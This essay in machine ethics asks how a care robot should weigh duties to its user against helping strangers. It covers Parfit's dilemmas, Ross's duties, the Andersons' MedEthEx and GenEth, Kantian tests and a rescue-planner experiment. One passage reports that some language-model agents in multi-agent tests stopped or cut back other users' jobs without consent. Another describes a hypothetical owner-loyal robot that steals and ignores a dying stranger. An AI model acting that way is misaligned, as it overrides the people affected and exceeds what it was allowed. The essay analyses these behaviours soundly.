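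### Promises, and one broken promise against two

Giving Ana's welfare extra weight gives the robot no more reason to keep promises that don't affect it. Suppose the robot has promised her that it will water a neighbour's garden, and she will never find out whether it did. The promise adds nothing to the sum, however large w is.

The usual remedy is to count a broken promise as bad in itself and subtract a penalty b from the outcome's score. If the robot promised to stay with Ana and everyone's welfare has equal weight, leaving scores 2.2 − b, so staying is better if b is more than 0.6. Unlike a loss of trust, the penalty still applies if Ana has forgotten the promise and nobody else knows about it. But the sum no longer measures welfare alone, and somebody has to decide how much happiness would make up for a broken promise.

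A penalty that is the same for every agent still gives the wrong answer in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. According to common sense, he should not break it. Yet if each broken promise is equally bad, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his. Sen's relative rankings can avoid this result. Because Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, he should rank breaking his own as worse than two other people breaking theirs. In the formula, his penalty for his own broken promise has to be larger than his penalties for Bert's and Carl's combined.

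With machines, it isn't obvious who occupies Abe's position. Suppose Ana's robot has promised to stay with her, but two robots of the same make have broken down and will fail to keep their own promises unless Ana's robot leaves to repair them. If the robot is the agent, it should stay. If the agent is the company behind all three promises, the robot should go, because the company would then break one of its own promises instead of two. The company seems the better candidate because it has to answer to the clients, but treating it as the agent gives Ana less protection. A designer who wants the robot to stay anyway could make promise-keeping a constraint.

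### How partial machines defeat their own aims

Suppose Bea has a robot too. Each robot can give either 2 units of welfare to its own user or 3 units to the other robot's user, and neither can affect the other's choice.

| | Bea's robot helps Bea | Bea's robot helps Ana |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's robot helps Ana** | Ana 2, Bea 2 | Ana 5, Bea 0 |
| **Ana's robot helps Bea** | Ana 0, Bea 5 | Ana 3, Bea 3 |

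Ana gets 2 more units if her own robot helps her, whatever Bea's robot does, and the same is true for Bea. If each robot favours its own user, both users get 2 units, but two ordinary utilitarian robots would have given them 3 each.

Parfit called cases like this Parent's Dilemmas. They can arise under any theory that gives different agents different aims, provided that each agent's success depends partly on what others do and no one's choice influences anyone else's. Agent-neutral theories avoid them by giving everyone the same aim. Parfit thought two-person cases were unlikely but cases involving many people were common. In one of his examples, poor fishermen each catch as much as they can to feed their children, and the overfishing leaves all the children worse fed. Another example, closer to Ana's and Bea's robots, starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each do what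 is best for themselves both end up worse off. If their lawyers choose for them and each puts the client first, both clients do worse.

The robots fall into the trap only if w is more than 1.5, because helping its own user adds 2w to a robot's score and helping the other user adds 3. With a weight of 1.3, Ana's robot would stay with her in the original case, and the two robots would still avoid the trap by helping each other's users. But any weight above 1 creates a trap in cases where the other user would gain more than the robot's own user, but less than w times as much.

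It isn't clear how serious this objection is. Parfit points out that a defender of self-interest can say the theory is meant only to guide each person in doing well, not to guide a whole group. A company that installs the same program in both robots can't give this answer, because it is deciding how both should act. Ana and Bea would presumably both ask for a different program if they saw the table.

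Parfit's solution is that, in these cases, everyone should ideally do what best achieves the aims of all, and that each person ought to do so if enough others will. Enough people cooperate when each cooperator's child or client does better than if nobody had cooperated. For Ana and Bea, that requires both robots. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, shows how to build this idea into relative rankings by ranking joint cooperation first for each agent. A weight w above 1.5 can't produce that ranking, because Ana's robot would score 5w if both robots helped Ana but only 3w + 3 if they cooperated. The designer would have to add a separate term for cooperation. Hammerton defends such additions against the charge that they are ad hoc, and notes that several critics of Parfit think common-sense morality already contains rules that prevent the problem.

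### Agreements between machines

An agreement would solve the two robots' problem if each could rely on the other to keep it, but partial agents have reason to mislead each other. Regan gives an example in which Jones asks Smith whether to help his own child or Smith's. On a theory on which parents should favour their own children, Jones should help his own child, but Smith should advise him to help Smith's. Similarly, if Bea asked for advice about her robot, Ana's robot might have reason to give her bad advice.

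Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, start from the view that an agent acting for someone must put that person first. Nobody would want an agent with access to their bank account to give their money to charity indiscriminately. They warn that promises between such agents may be only "cheap talk". People can start and terminate AI agents at will, so the agents may lack the stable reputation that would give them a reason to keep their word.

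An enforceable contract can solve this by changing the payoffs. Suppose Ana's and Bea's robots agree to help each other's users, and that a robot that breaks the agreement must transfer something worth 2.5 units from its own user to the other's. If Ana's robot helps Ana instead, she gains 2 units and gives up 2.5, while Bea loses 3 and receives 2.5. Ana and Bea both end up 0.5 units worse off, so the robot will keep the agreement no matter how much weight it gives Ana's welfare.

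The robots could also hand their decisions to a mediator. If both do so, the mediator has each robot help the other's user. If only one does, the mediator has that robot help its own user, so neither robot risks being the only one to cooperate.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models on four dilemmas of this kind. Without special arrangements, the models consistently failed to cooperate. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners kept changing. Wyse and colleagues had pairs of agents play a board game in which they often needed each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Contracts that the agents negotiated and the game enforced could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

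Their agents did poorly when one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. The three strangers in Ana's case are in an even weaker position if they have no robots and nothing to offer in return. Agreements can stop partial machines from harming each other's users but may do nothing for people whom no machine represents.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. Teams did worse in all four settings. In one, 4 to 16 researchers shared a limited computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30%.

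Parfit's problem explains only part of this. In larger teams, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In another setting, programmers' agents competed to get their users' code into a software release before a deadline. Their teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value. This rose to 97% when every agent knew a common order of priority and a lead agent announced which item to drop, which was better than the single agent did without such instructions. So a town full of care robots may need to agree on whose needs come first, as well as have a way to make deals.

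Some kinds of help may also be impossible to trade. Parfit thought that if his child was in danger, he should aim for the child to be saved, whether or not by him. But he allowed that there may be other benefits a child should receive from a parent. It may make no difference to Ana which robot brings her medicine. If unfamiliar carers frighten her, though, Bea's robot may not be able to give her the 3 units in the table.

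### A machine loyal only to its owner

At the extreme, a machine gives its owner a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. Russell calls this "loyal" AI, and imagines a robot, Robbie, that serves a woman named Harriet. If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie will avoid harming them, because that would go against her preferences. But if she doesn't care, Robbie might steal from online bank accounts to enrich her. Making Harriet or the manufacturer legally liable would only give Robbie a reason to steal without getting caught.

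Even if laws somehow prevented outright crimes, Robbie would find many legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense. It would cut in line at the supermarket, and would walk past someone having a heart attack to keep her ice cream from melting. If Harriet were a sadist, Robbie would look for ways to hurt people. Russell concludes that a loyal machine must also take other people's preferences into account.

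In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that giving Harriet any more weight than other people could also lead Robbie to steal for her, so Russell's compromise has the same fault. The weighted formula has this result, at least before the robot considers punishment or lost trust. With a weight of 1.25 on Ana, her robot would take something worth 1.0 to a stranger if it was worth more than 0.8 to her. With a weight of 10, the robot would take it if it was worth more than 0.1 to her. A carer owes her patient extra help, but she has no right to rob other people for the patient. The formula leaves out this difference because it counts a stranger's loss the same whether the robot robs him or fails to help him.

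Hanson also thinks Russell pictures a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everybody had one, the other robots would watch for violations and work together to discourage them. Robot servants would then cause no more cheating than equally clever human servants do.

This answer is reasonable for theft, because a victim's robot would have a strong reason to act, but it is less convincing for general policing. Keeping watch over a whole town benefits everyone, but each loyal robot would do better for its owner by leaving the work to the others, which is another of Parfit's many-person dilemmas. In tests by Paliskara and colleagues, having their own agents did not always protect users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, although such runs usually produced more value overall. Claude Opus 5 agents never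 did this.

Policing wouldn't help the person having a heart attack, because Robbie breaks no law by walking past. A human servant on the same errand would probably stop because she has her own duties to a stranger in danger, but Robbie would stop only if Harriet wanted it to.

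## Replacing the single sum with duties and commitments

Robbie's thefts suggest that combining every consideration into one total may be a mistake. A designer could give a machine several separate duties, such as not harming people and keeping promises, and a way to decide which prevails when they conflict. Or the machine could have one commitment, such as looking after Ana, and do good elsewhere only when it can still keep that commitment. Researchers have built working versions of both designs.

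### Ross's seven duties

Ross thought that people have several basic duties that don't derive from any single principle. He called each a *prima facie* duty, meaning one that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. If you promised to meet a friend for lunch and pass a road accident on the way, you have a duty to keep your promise and a duty to help. You ought to fulfill whichever duty is weightier in that situation. Ross listed seven duties and accepted that the list might need changes.

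| Duty | What it requires | To whom the agent owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Keep promises and agreements | The person who received the promise |
| Reparation | Make up for wrongs you have done | The person you wronged |
| Gratitude | Return favours | The person who did you the favour |
| Justice | See that people get what they deserve | Everyone |
| Beneficence | Make other people's lives better | Everyone |
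| Non-maleficence | Avoid harming people | Everyone |
| Self-improvement | Develop your own character and abilities | Yourself |

Fidelity, reparation and gratitude are special obligations because each depends on something that has happened between the agent and a particular person. If Ana's robot promised to stay with her, it has a duty of fidelity to her, and if it dropped her last week, it has a duty of reparation too.

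The list has no separate entry for roles. If nobody promised Ana anything, her defenders would have to argue that assigning a robot to her was an implicit promise. That isn't far-fetched, because Ross also counted implicit promises. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he says that merely entering into a conversation seems to imply a promise not to lie.

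JEREMY's designers adopted Ross's list because they were worried about rights, although it seems well suited to Ana's case. Anderson and colleagues liked that Ross separates doing good from avoiding harm, and treated the duty not to harm as the stronger one. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, add that utilitarianism ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour. This objection concerns the past, but it is about justice to everyone rather than what an agent owes its own patient or friend.

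They also saw a serious gap in Ross's theory. He gave no procedure beyond intuition for settling conflicts between duties, so people could justify whatever they felt like doing by declaring the duty in its favour the weightiest. Anderson and colleagues tried to fill the gap with Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which goes back and forth between principles and particular cases. They would collect cases on which ethicists agreed, have a program find a principle that fitted them, then test the principle on further cases.

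### Learning a principle from four cases

Their first program of this kind, MedEthEx, advises on a single type of dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision.

Anderson and colleagues took their duties from a standard work on medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which has four: beneficence, non-maleficence, justice and respect for the patient's autonomy. This dilemma involves all but justice. Each act gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for the greatest satisfaction. For non-maleficence, −2 means the act will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. For autonomy, accepting a refusal scores 2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous and 1 if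 she doesn't, while trying again scores −1. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough and isn't influenced too much by outside pressure, pain or irrational fear.

The possible scores produce 18 cases. The team trained the program on four of them, using ethicists' judgments about which act was better. Each number in the table is the better act's score minus the other act's, so a negative number means the duty counts against the better act.

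| What the patient refuses, and why | Better act | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug to relieve the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
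| Simple surgery to remove a growth on his face, because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

MedEthEx learned from these cases by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. It searches for a rule that holds for every pair of acts in which the better act comes first, and fails when the pair is reversed. The rule it found has four clauses, and one act is preferable to another if at least one of them is true:

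- Autonomy favours the act by at least 3.
- Non-maleficence counts against the act by at most 1, beneficence by at most 3, and autonomy by at most 1.
- Non-maleficence favours the act by at least 1, and autonomy counts against it by at most 2.
- Beneficence favours the act by at least 3, and autonomy counts against it by at most 2.

Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. The principle also covered the other 14 cases.

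Anderson and colleagues used rules because they thought fixed weights could not capture how the duties relate. No set of positive weights fits both their chemotherapy and antibiotic training cases. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so n + b must be more than a. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(n + b), so n + b must be less than three quarters of a.

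But this result depends on the scale. If a fully autonomous refusal counted as a difference of 9 instead of 3, and the weights were 4 for non-maleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy, then non-maleficence and beneficence together could contribute at most 24 against the refusal, which would count for 27. The weighted sum gives the same answers as the learned principle for the other decisions too. So replacing the sum with a rule may change less than it seems, because a sum can give the same answers as a rule if one item has enough weight. For Ana, it matters more whether any of the items refers to what somebody owes her, and none of these three does.

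### EthEl and GenEth

Michael and Susan Anderson used the same three duties for EthEl, a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. Lucas and Comstock's *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* scores the robot's options for a patient called Edith on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. An hour after Edith was due to take a pill, waiting longer will do no harm, so reminding her scores (0, 0, −1) and leaving her alone scores (0, 0, 2). As the hours pass, the score for reminding her rises to (1, 1, −1) and then to (2, 2, −1), and the robot reminds her. If she still refuses, it has to decide whether to notify a nurse or relative. Lucas and Comstock simplify the Andersons' approach by adding up the three numbers, since the Andersons rejected fixed weights.

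All of these scores concern Edith, so EthEl is loyal to her only in the way the first version of Utilibot is loyal to its single user. If a designer added a neighbour who had fallen and gave EthEl the same three duties to both people, the robot would have no more reason to help Edith than to help the neighbour.

The Andersons did consider a conflict between two people in an article for Scientific American, in which two care home residents want to watch different television programmes at the same time. The robot gives the remote control to one of them and explains to the other that she watched her favourite show the day before. The past matters, as it does with a promise, but only because everyone should get a turn, and the robot has no special tie to either resident.

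GenEth, a later program, could in principle learn about such ties because it starts without a list of duties. Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain that an ethicist enters pairs of acts, says which act in each pair is better, and names the features that matter. The program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have identical features but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or a finer scale that distinguishes them.

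Suppose an ethicist enters Ana's case into GenEth and decides that the robot should leave. The ethicist then enters a case with the same welfare figures, in which the robot has promised to stay, and decides that it should stay. GenEth would report a contradiction, and to remove it the ethicist would have to add a feature such as "keeps a promise". GenEth would then have identified the point on which critics disagree with JEREMY, but only because the ethicist judged the second case as those critics would.

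The published example for GenEth has no feature of this kind. It concerns a car that may take control from its driver. The features are avoiding collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, obeying the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. In one case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. The scores would be the same whether the passenger was the driver's daughter or a hitchhiker.

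Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions each about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. That figure is less impressive because 60% of the questions came from the training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. In every dilemma, though, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

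### A duty to honour commitments

The Andersons eventually added a duty that resembles fidelity. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot for elderly people with seven duties, developed with GenEth, one of which is to "maximize honor commitments". The others include respecting autonomy, doing good to the patient and keeping the robot ready for work. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medicine, engage her in an activity, warn her, notify an overseer or look for a task. In their example, reminding her scores 1 for honouring commitments and every other act scores −1, so the robot reminds her. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running the design in simulation and on a real robot.

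*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives the robot's full principle. The principle has ten clauses, each setting a minimum difference for every duty. Looking for a task scores 2 points higher than reminding the patient on doing good to her, but 2 points lower on honouring commitments, and the robot still reminds her.

The ten clauses protect commitments very strongly. None of them allows an act to rank higher if it is more than 1 point worse on honouring commitments, so an act that breaks a commitment (−1) can't rank above one that keeps it (1), however much good it would do. But if keeping the commitment would also cause the patient more harm, that act may satisfy none of the clauses either, and then the principle doesn't rank the two acts.

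The commitment doesn't make the robot keep reminding a patient who has already had a reminder and refused her medicine. Liao and colleagues score another reminder at −1 for honouring commitments, and the robot instead warns her that it will notify an overseer.

This is a real step towards recognising special obligations, but the score doesn't record who is owed the commitment. The robot gives reminders on a doctor's orders, so it might owe them to the patient, the doctor or both. This hardly matters with one patient, but if the robot had promised to help both Ana and Bea at eleven o'clock, a designer would have to record each promise separately, including which of them could release the robot from it. The seven duties also include nothing like gratitude or reparation.

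Some more recent work keeps even less of Ross. Ashkinaze and colleagues adapted his duties to test whether language models could recognise a user's values. They turned fidelity into "An Agent should be honest and truthful", which leaves out keeping promises. They made reparation a duty to correct past errors, without mentioning the person who suffered from them. They dropped gratitude because it was unclear what a grateful assistant should do. They also drew on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, which separates concern for the people close to you from concern for everyone. This restored some partiality, because they adapted concern for people close to you into improving the welfare of an agent's own users.

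Their results also suggest why teaching a machine loyalty by example could be hard. They showed nine models a series of choices in which a user always preferred, for example, options that were both fair and formally worded. They then separated the two features and asked which option the user would choose. The models picked the option that matched the underlying value only 30% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. GenEth avoids this problem because an ethicist tells it which features matter.

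A designer can also skip the learning and write down a fixed order of values. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that AI agents act on, includes a set of instructions that tells an agent to ask which action better honours "justified commitments to the user, team, organization, or in-group" and to rank loyalty above fairness. But a utilitarian could accept the instruction about commitments and say that no commitment to Ana is "justified" when leaving would do more good.

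### Relying on ethicists' intuitions

The Andersons' method is only as good as the judgments that go into it. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that an intuition isn't an argument, and that experiments have found that irrelevant details of a situation sway people's moral intuitions. They doubt that professional ethicists do much better, although they admit that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions directly. They also find it odd to build machines to avoid human error and then train them on human intuitions.

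Intuitions are hard to avoid entirely. Lucas and Comstock want machines to become utilitarian eventually, but they would still set HedonMed's first values by expert judgment, and they ask where else anyone could begin. The objection from special obligations also depends on an intuition, so someone who rejects all intuitions loses the main reason to think that JEREMY gets Ana's case wrong, as well as a reason to trust MedEthEx.

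The method's reliance on agreement is a more specific problem. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they recommend keeping humans involved in such cases. Ethicists do disagree about special obligations, as Godwin's and Ross's views show. But Hooker and Kim point out that not making a choice is itself a choice. If Ana's robot waits for a person to decide, it stays with her in the meantime, and the strangers may be beyond help by the time someone answers.

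Hooker and Kim's other main objection is that the value placed on a person's autonomy would have to depend on how many people gain from violating it. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will please the media and raise its share price. If 10,000 people each gain 1 unit of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the total. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the manager's autonomy should be worth so much more in the first case.

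This objection is strong against a machine that adds up its duties, but less so against the Andersons' machines, which apply clauses. Each score also already reflects the number of people affected and cannot exceed 2, so 10,000 shareholders could not outweigh the manager just by being numerous. But once a benefit to strangers reaches 2, adding more strangers makes no difference, so a machine may be unable to tell an emergency that affects eight people from one that affects eight hundred.

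### A Kantian machine

Hooker and Kim propose to derive a machine's rules from the Kantian requirement that its reasons be consistent. People act for reasons, so every action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which Hooker and Kim call an *action plan*. They treat the programmer as the moral agent and ask which plans she could ethically build into a machine. An acceptable plan must pass three tests.

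The generalisation test asks whether the agent can rationally believe that her reasons would still apply if everyone who had those reasons did the same thing. Suppose someone steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. The agent must also state her reasons honestly and in their most general form. An ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss can't pass the test by saying that his plan applies only to meetings with bosses. If he would do the same whenever it was important to be on time, that is his real reason.

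The autonomy test rules out plans that interfere with other people's ethical plans, for example by coercion or injury. Hooker and Kim disagree with the Andersons, who assumed that a robot violates a patient's autonomy if it tells a supervisor that he has refused his medicine. Telling the supervisor doesn't stop the patient from doing anything he plans to do. If he lost privileges as a result, telling the supervisor could interfere with his plans, unless he had given informed consent to the rule that imposed the loss.

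The third test is utilitarian. Among the plans that pass the other two, the agent has to choose one that she can rationally believe will produce the most utility.

These tests give Ana limited protection. They do rule out a company's plan to have its robot promise to stay, so that she will trust it, while intending it to leave for any small gain. If every company did this, nobody would believe the promise. But suppose the robot has made no promise and leaves because three people nearby need help. That reason would still apply if every robot acted on it. Leaving doesn't coerce or injure Ana, unless perhaps she is in the bath and can't get out alone. The plan therefore seems to pass the first two tests, and the utilitarian test then favours leaving by 2.2 to 1.6, as JEREMY did.

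The company's sincere promise is harder to assess. A Kantian might say that if everyone broke promises whenever this did slightly more good, people would stop relying on them. They probably would, but the strangers would still need help, so the robot would still have its reason to leave. To protect Ana, the Kantian would have to treat the promise itself as a reason to stay, as Ross did.

The Kantian design does help with the complaint about reasons. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) describes a household robot that doesn't wash the dishes and, when asked why, explains that its mechanic found rust in its joints and told it to avoid water. A robot that worked this way could tell Ana that it was staying because it had said it would, and this would truthfully describe the rule it was following.

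Role-based ethics starts from the relationship instead. In the Confucian tradition, people learn what they owe to others by learning to be a good parent, child, spouse, sibling, ruler or friend, and nobody has to derive these duties from a general duty to do good. The Mohists, early critics of Confucianism, argued for impartial care, so the dispute is about two thousand years older than utilitarianism. A robot designed on Confucian lines would base its decisions on what a good carer does for her patient. Adam Poulsen, in his part of Poulsen and colleagues, makes the related suggestion that good care depends on decisions made within the relationship between carer and patient. He would let care robots adapt to each patient's values, but only in situations that their designers had defined in advance. This approach is promising for everyday care, but it doesn't settle when a good carer should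 leave her patient to help strangers, and it needs some way to reject roles that nobody ought to fill.

### Five planners and one assigned victim

In September 2026, Héctor Muñoz-Avila, David Aha and Paola Rizzo published an experiment much closer to Ana's case than MedEthEx. For *Moral Rebel Agents*, they built five planners (programs that work out a sequence of steps towards a goal) and assigned each to rescue one particular victim when other people also needed help.

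The planners worked in a simulated disaster area, a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven in one corner. A user assigned one of the five victims to the planner. The rescue vehicle could carry two people and had to reach each victim within 45 units of time. Every planner ran on the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. In one, entering a hazardous square added five units of time. In the other, it added no time but still broke a rule against entering hazards.

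All five planners began with the same plan for reaching the assigned victim but differed in what could make them change it along the way. The last column of the table shows how often each planner saved the assigned victim when hazards caused no delay.

| Planner | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amoral" (simply obeys) | No | No | No | 100% |
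| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic (follows the hazard rule) | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The researchers compare the planners using an example in which a user assigns a victim called John. The amoral planner drives straight to him through the hazards. The utilitarian planner starts on the same route, but detours to pick up Sheila and doesn't reach John in time. The utilitarian-deontic planner makes the same detour by a safer route and also fails to save John. The deontic planner goes around the hazards and saves John, but nobody else. The dutiful planner calculates that it can't pick up Sheila and still reach John in time, so it saves him first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

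The utilitarian planner scores a state of the world, *s*, as follows:

U(s) = 100 × people rescued + 50 × people on board − 100 × people dead − hazard exposure − time

When another victim is within five squares and the vehicle has room, the planner imagines the state *s′* just after it has picked that person up. The three planners that stop for other victims use different rules to decide whether to make the detour:

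- The utilitarian planner goes if U(s′) is greater than U(s).
- The utilitarian-deontic planner goes if U(s′) is greater than U(s) and the hazard rule allows it to help that victim.
- The dutiful planner goes if both of those conditions hold and it can still save the assigned victim afterwards. It makes at most one such detour per mission.

The formula contains nothing about who was assigned. John counts for 100 if he lives and −100 if he dies, just like everyone else.

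### Why the hazard rule did not protect the assigned victim

Philosophers often suggest that a utilitarian machine needs some rules it may not break. The utilitarian-deontic planner had one and never broke it, yet it saved the assigned victim only 50.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the purely utilitarian planner. The rule was about places, so it gave the planner no reason to put John before Sheila. It also forced the planner to take longer routes, which may have left less time to reach John after a detour.

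The rule's drawback is clearer with the deontic planner, which never stopped for anyone else. When hazards added no time, it failed to save the assigned victim in 18.9% of runs, while the amoral planner, which drove straight through them, never failed. Some of these failures may be due to the deontic planner's crude method of replacing one step at a time without planning a new route. When hazards did add time, avoiding them helped, and the deontic planner saved the assigned victim in 81.3% of runs, compared with 72.6% for the amoral planner.

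A rule against killing or stealing wouldn't stop a robot from leaving Ana either. To protect what the robot owes her, a designer needs a rule that mentions her, or at least "the assigned person".

The dutiful planner, which had such a rule, saved the assigned victim as often as the deontic planner did and still helped other people. When hazards carried no time penalty, it rescued an average of 1.540 people per run, compared with 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic planner. Excluding assigned victims, the averages were 0.729 and 0.854. So the commitment reduced rescues of other victims, but it increased rescues of assigned victims by more. With the time penalty, the dutiful planner rescued more people on average than any of the other four.

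The dutiful planner's better results could come from its commitment or from looking further ahead, so the experiment doesn't show that commitments save more lives than maximising does. The utilitarian planner looks only as far as the next pick-up. Picking up a victim four safe squares away adds 50 points for having them on board and subtracts about 4 for time, so the planner makes the detour even if the delay means that John will die twenty steps later. It counts his death only if he dies during the detour. The dutiful planner looks further ahead because it checks whether it can still reach John.

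A fair test would need a planner that compared whole missions and chose the one expected to save the most people. If it had accurate information and could consider every possible route, it could not do worse on average than the dutiful planner, because it could always copy the dutiful planner's route. But it would sometimes abandon John to save two others. Comparing the two planners would show how many more people could be saved on average without the commitment, which is what a utilitarian would want to know.

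The result does support the more modest claim that a planner with limited foresight may do more good if it finishes what it has started. This is close to Hare's reason for teaching people firm principles, so a utilitarian can accept it.

### When a commitment should yield

Ana's robot could follow the dutiful planner's rule, which lets it help other people only if it can still look after her. In the original case it can't do both, so it stays with her. It would also stay if there were thirty strangers, because the rule doesn't involve comparing their losses with hers.

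The rule is less rigid when Ana's needs can wait. Suppose she needs help with lunch at noon and three strangers need the robot for half an hour at ten. The robot can help them and return before noon. If Ana doesn't mind, this scores 3.0 for the strangers and 1.6 for her, or 4.6 in total, so JEREMY would also recommend it if the user entered it as an option. Many apparent conflicts between loyalty and the general good may be avoidable in this way, and a robot that plans well will face fewer of them.

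A rescue ends when the victim reaches the safe haven, but looking after Ana has no such end. A robot whose task is to keep Ana company can never leave, while one that must be there when she needs to eat, wash or take her medicine has some free hours every day. The planner also treats success as yes-or-no. In a real town, any trip slightly raises the chance that the robot will be late, so a strict rule would keep it indoors. The designer has to decide how much risk Ana should bear, and ideally she would have a say.

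The commitment also needs an exception for disasters. The designer could let the robot leave if the net gain in welfare were more than, say, 5. With *n* strangers the gain is n − 2.4, so the robot would stay for seven strangers and leave for eight. Giving Ana's welfare a weight of 3 has the same result, since 3 × 2.4 is 7.2. But the two methods differ when Ana needs very little. Suppose late tea would cause her a loss of only 0.2, while each stranger would still lose 1.0. With the weight, her loss counts as 0.6, so the robot leaves to help even one stranger. With the threshold, the robot stays to make the tea even when five strangers need help, because the net gain from leaving is only 4.8.

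The weight seems better for a duty of care, which should depend on how much care someone needs. The threshold is closer to how people think about promises, which have some force even when little depends on them. But 5 is far too high for a promise to make tea. Both methods have the earlier problem with adding up tiny benefits. To avoid it, the designer could count only people who each stand to lose at least, say, 0.8, which would include the original three strangers but nobody with only 0.2 at stake.

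A commitment should also lapse when the robot can no longer keep it, but the dutiful planner's rule, read literally, keeps it in force. If John is already beyond saving, no detour can leave the planner able to save him, so the rule forbids it to stop for anyone else. The researchers describe the planner as preserving commitments while they remain feasible, and a rule that matched this description would let the planner stop for others once it could no longer save John.

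Ana could also release the robot, but the planner's rule doesn't account for this. In the simulation, the user assigns the victim, and John has no say in whether the vehicle comes for him or Sheila. A carer's program would need to record that Ana can send the robot away, and probably that a passing stranger can't.

Ross's list includes a duty of reparation, which the dutiful planner lacks and which matters even when the robot is right to leave. When the planner gives up a task, it just drops the task from its list, whereas a robot with this duty would replace it with a new one, such as seeing to whatever Ana had missed while the robot was away.

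## What people expect of machines that advise them or act for them

A company choosing between a robot that keeps its commitments and one that maximises total welfare would want to know which one people would trust and buy. Psychologists have asked several thousand people how they judge someone who helps a stranger before a relative, what they expect from an AI adviser, and which self-driving car they would ride in, though they haven't asked anyone about Ana's case.

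### Helping a stranger before a relative

*What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) reports five online studies in the United States with 1,399 participants in total. In one story, John sees two people moving into flats on his corridor, a stranger and a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years, and he helps only one of them with her furniture. In other versions only one person is moving in, so John doesn't have to choose. Participants rated how morally good and how trustworthy he was.

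When only one person needed help, the 209 participants in the first study thought slightly better of John for helping a stranger (6.27 on a seven-point scale) than for helping his cousin (6.07). When he had to choose between them, participants thought better of him for helping his cousin (5.35) than for helping the stranger (4.91). This second difference is a Cohen's d of 0.38, where d is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

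The fourth study (305 people) also asked whether John had fulfilled or violated an obligation, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 meant neither. His average rating was 6.27 when he chose his cousin and 5.20 when he chose the stranger. So participants gave him less credit when he passed over his cousin, but on average they didn't think he had violated an obligation. This judgment is milder than the one behind the objection from special obligations, which is that someone who does this sometimes acts wrongly.

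The fifth study (388 people) added roles that call for impartiality. In one story, a professor called Debbie gets emails from two students who want to talk about graduate school, and one of them is her cousin's daughter. The table shows the average ratings, out of 7, when the person in the story had to choose.

| Situation and rating | Helped the stranger | Helped the relative | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
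| Everyday life: moral goodness | 4.56 | 5.33 | 0.64 |
| Everyday life: trustworthiness | 4.43 | 5.44 | 0.83 |
| Impartial role: moral goodness | 4.65 | 4.30 | 0.28 |
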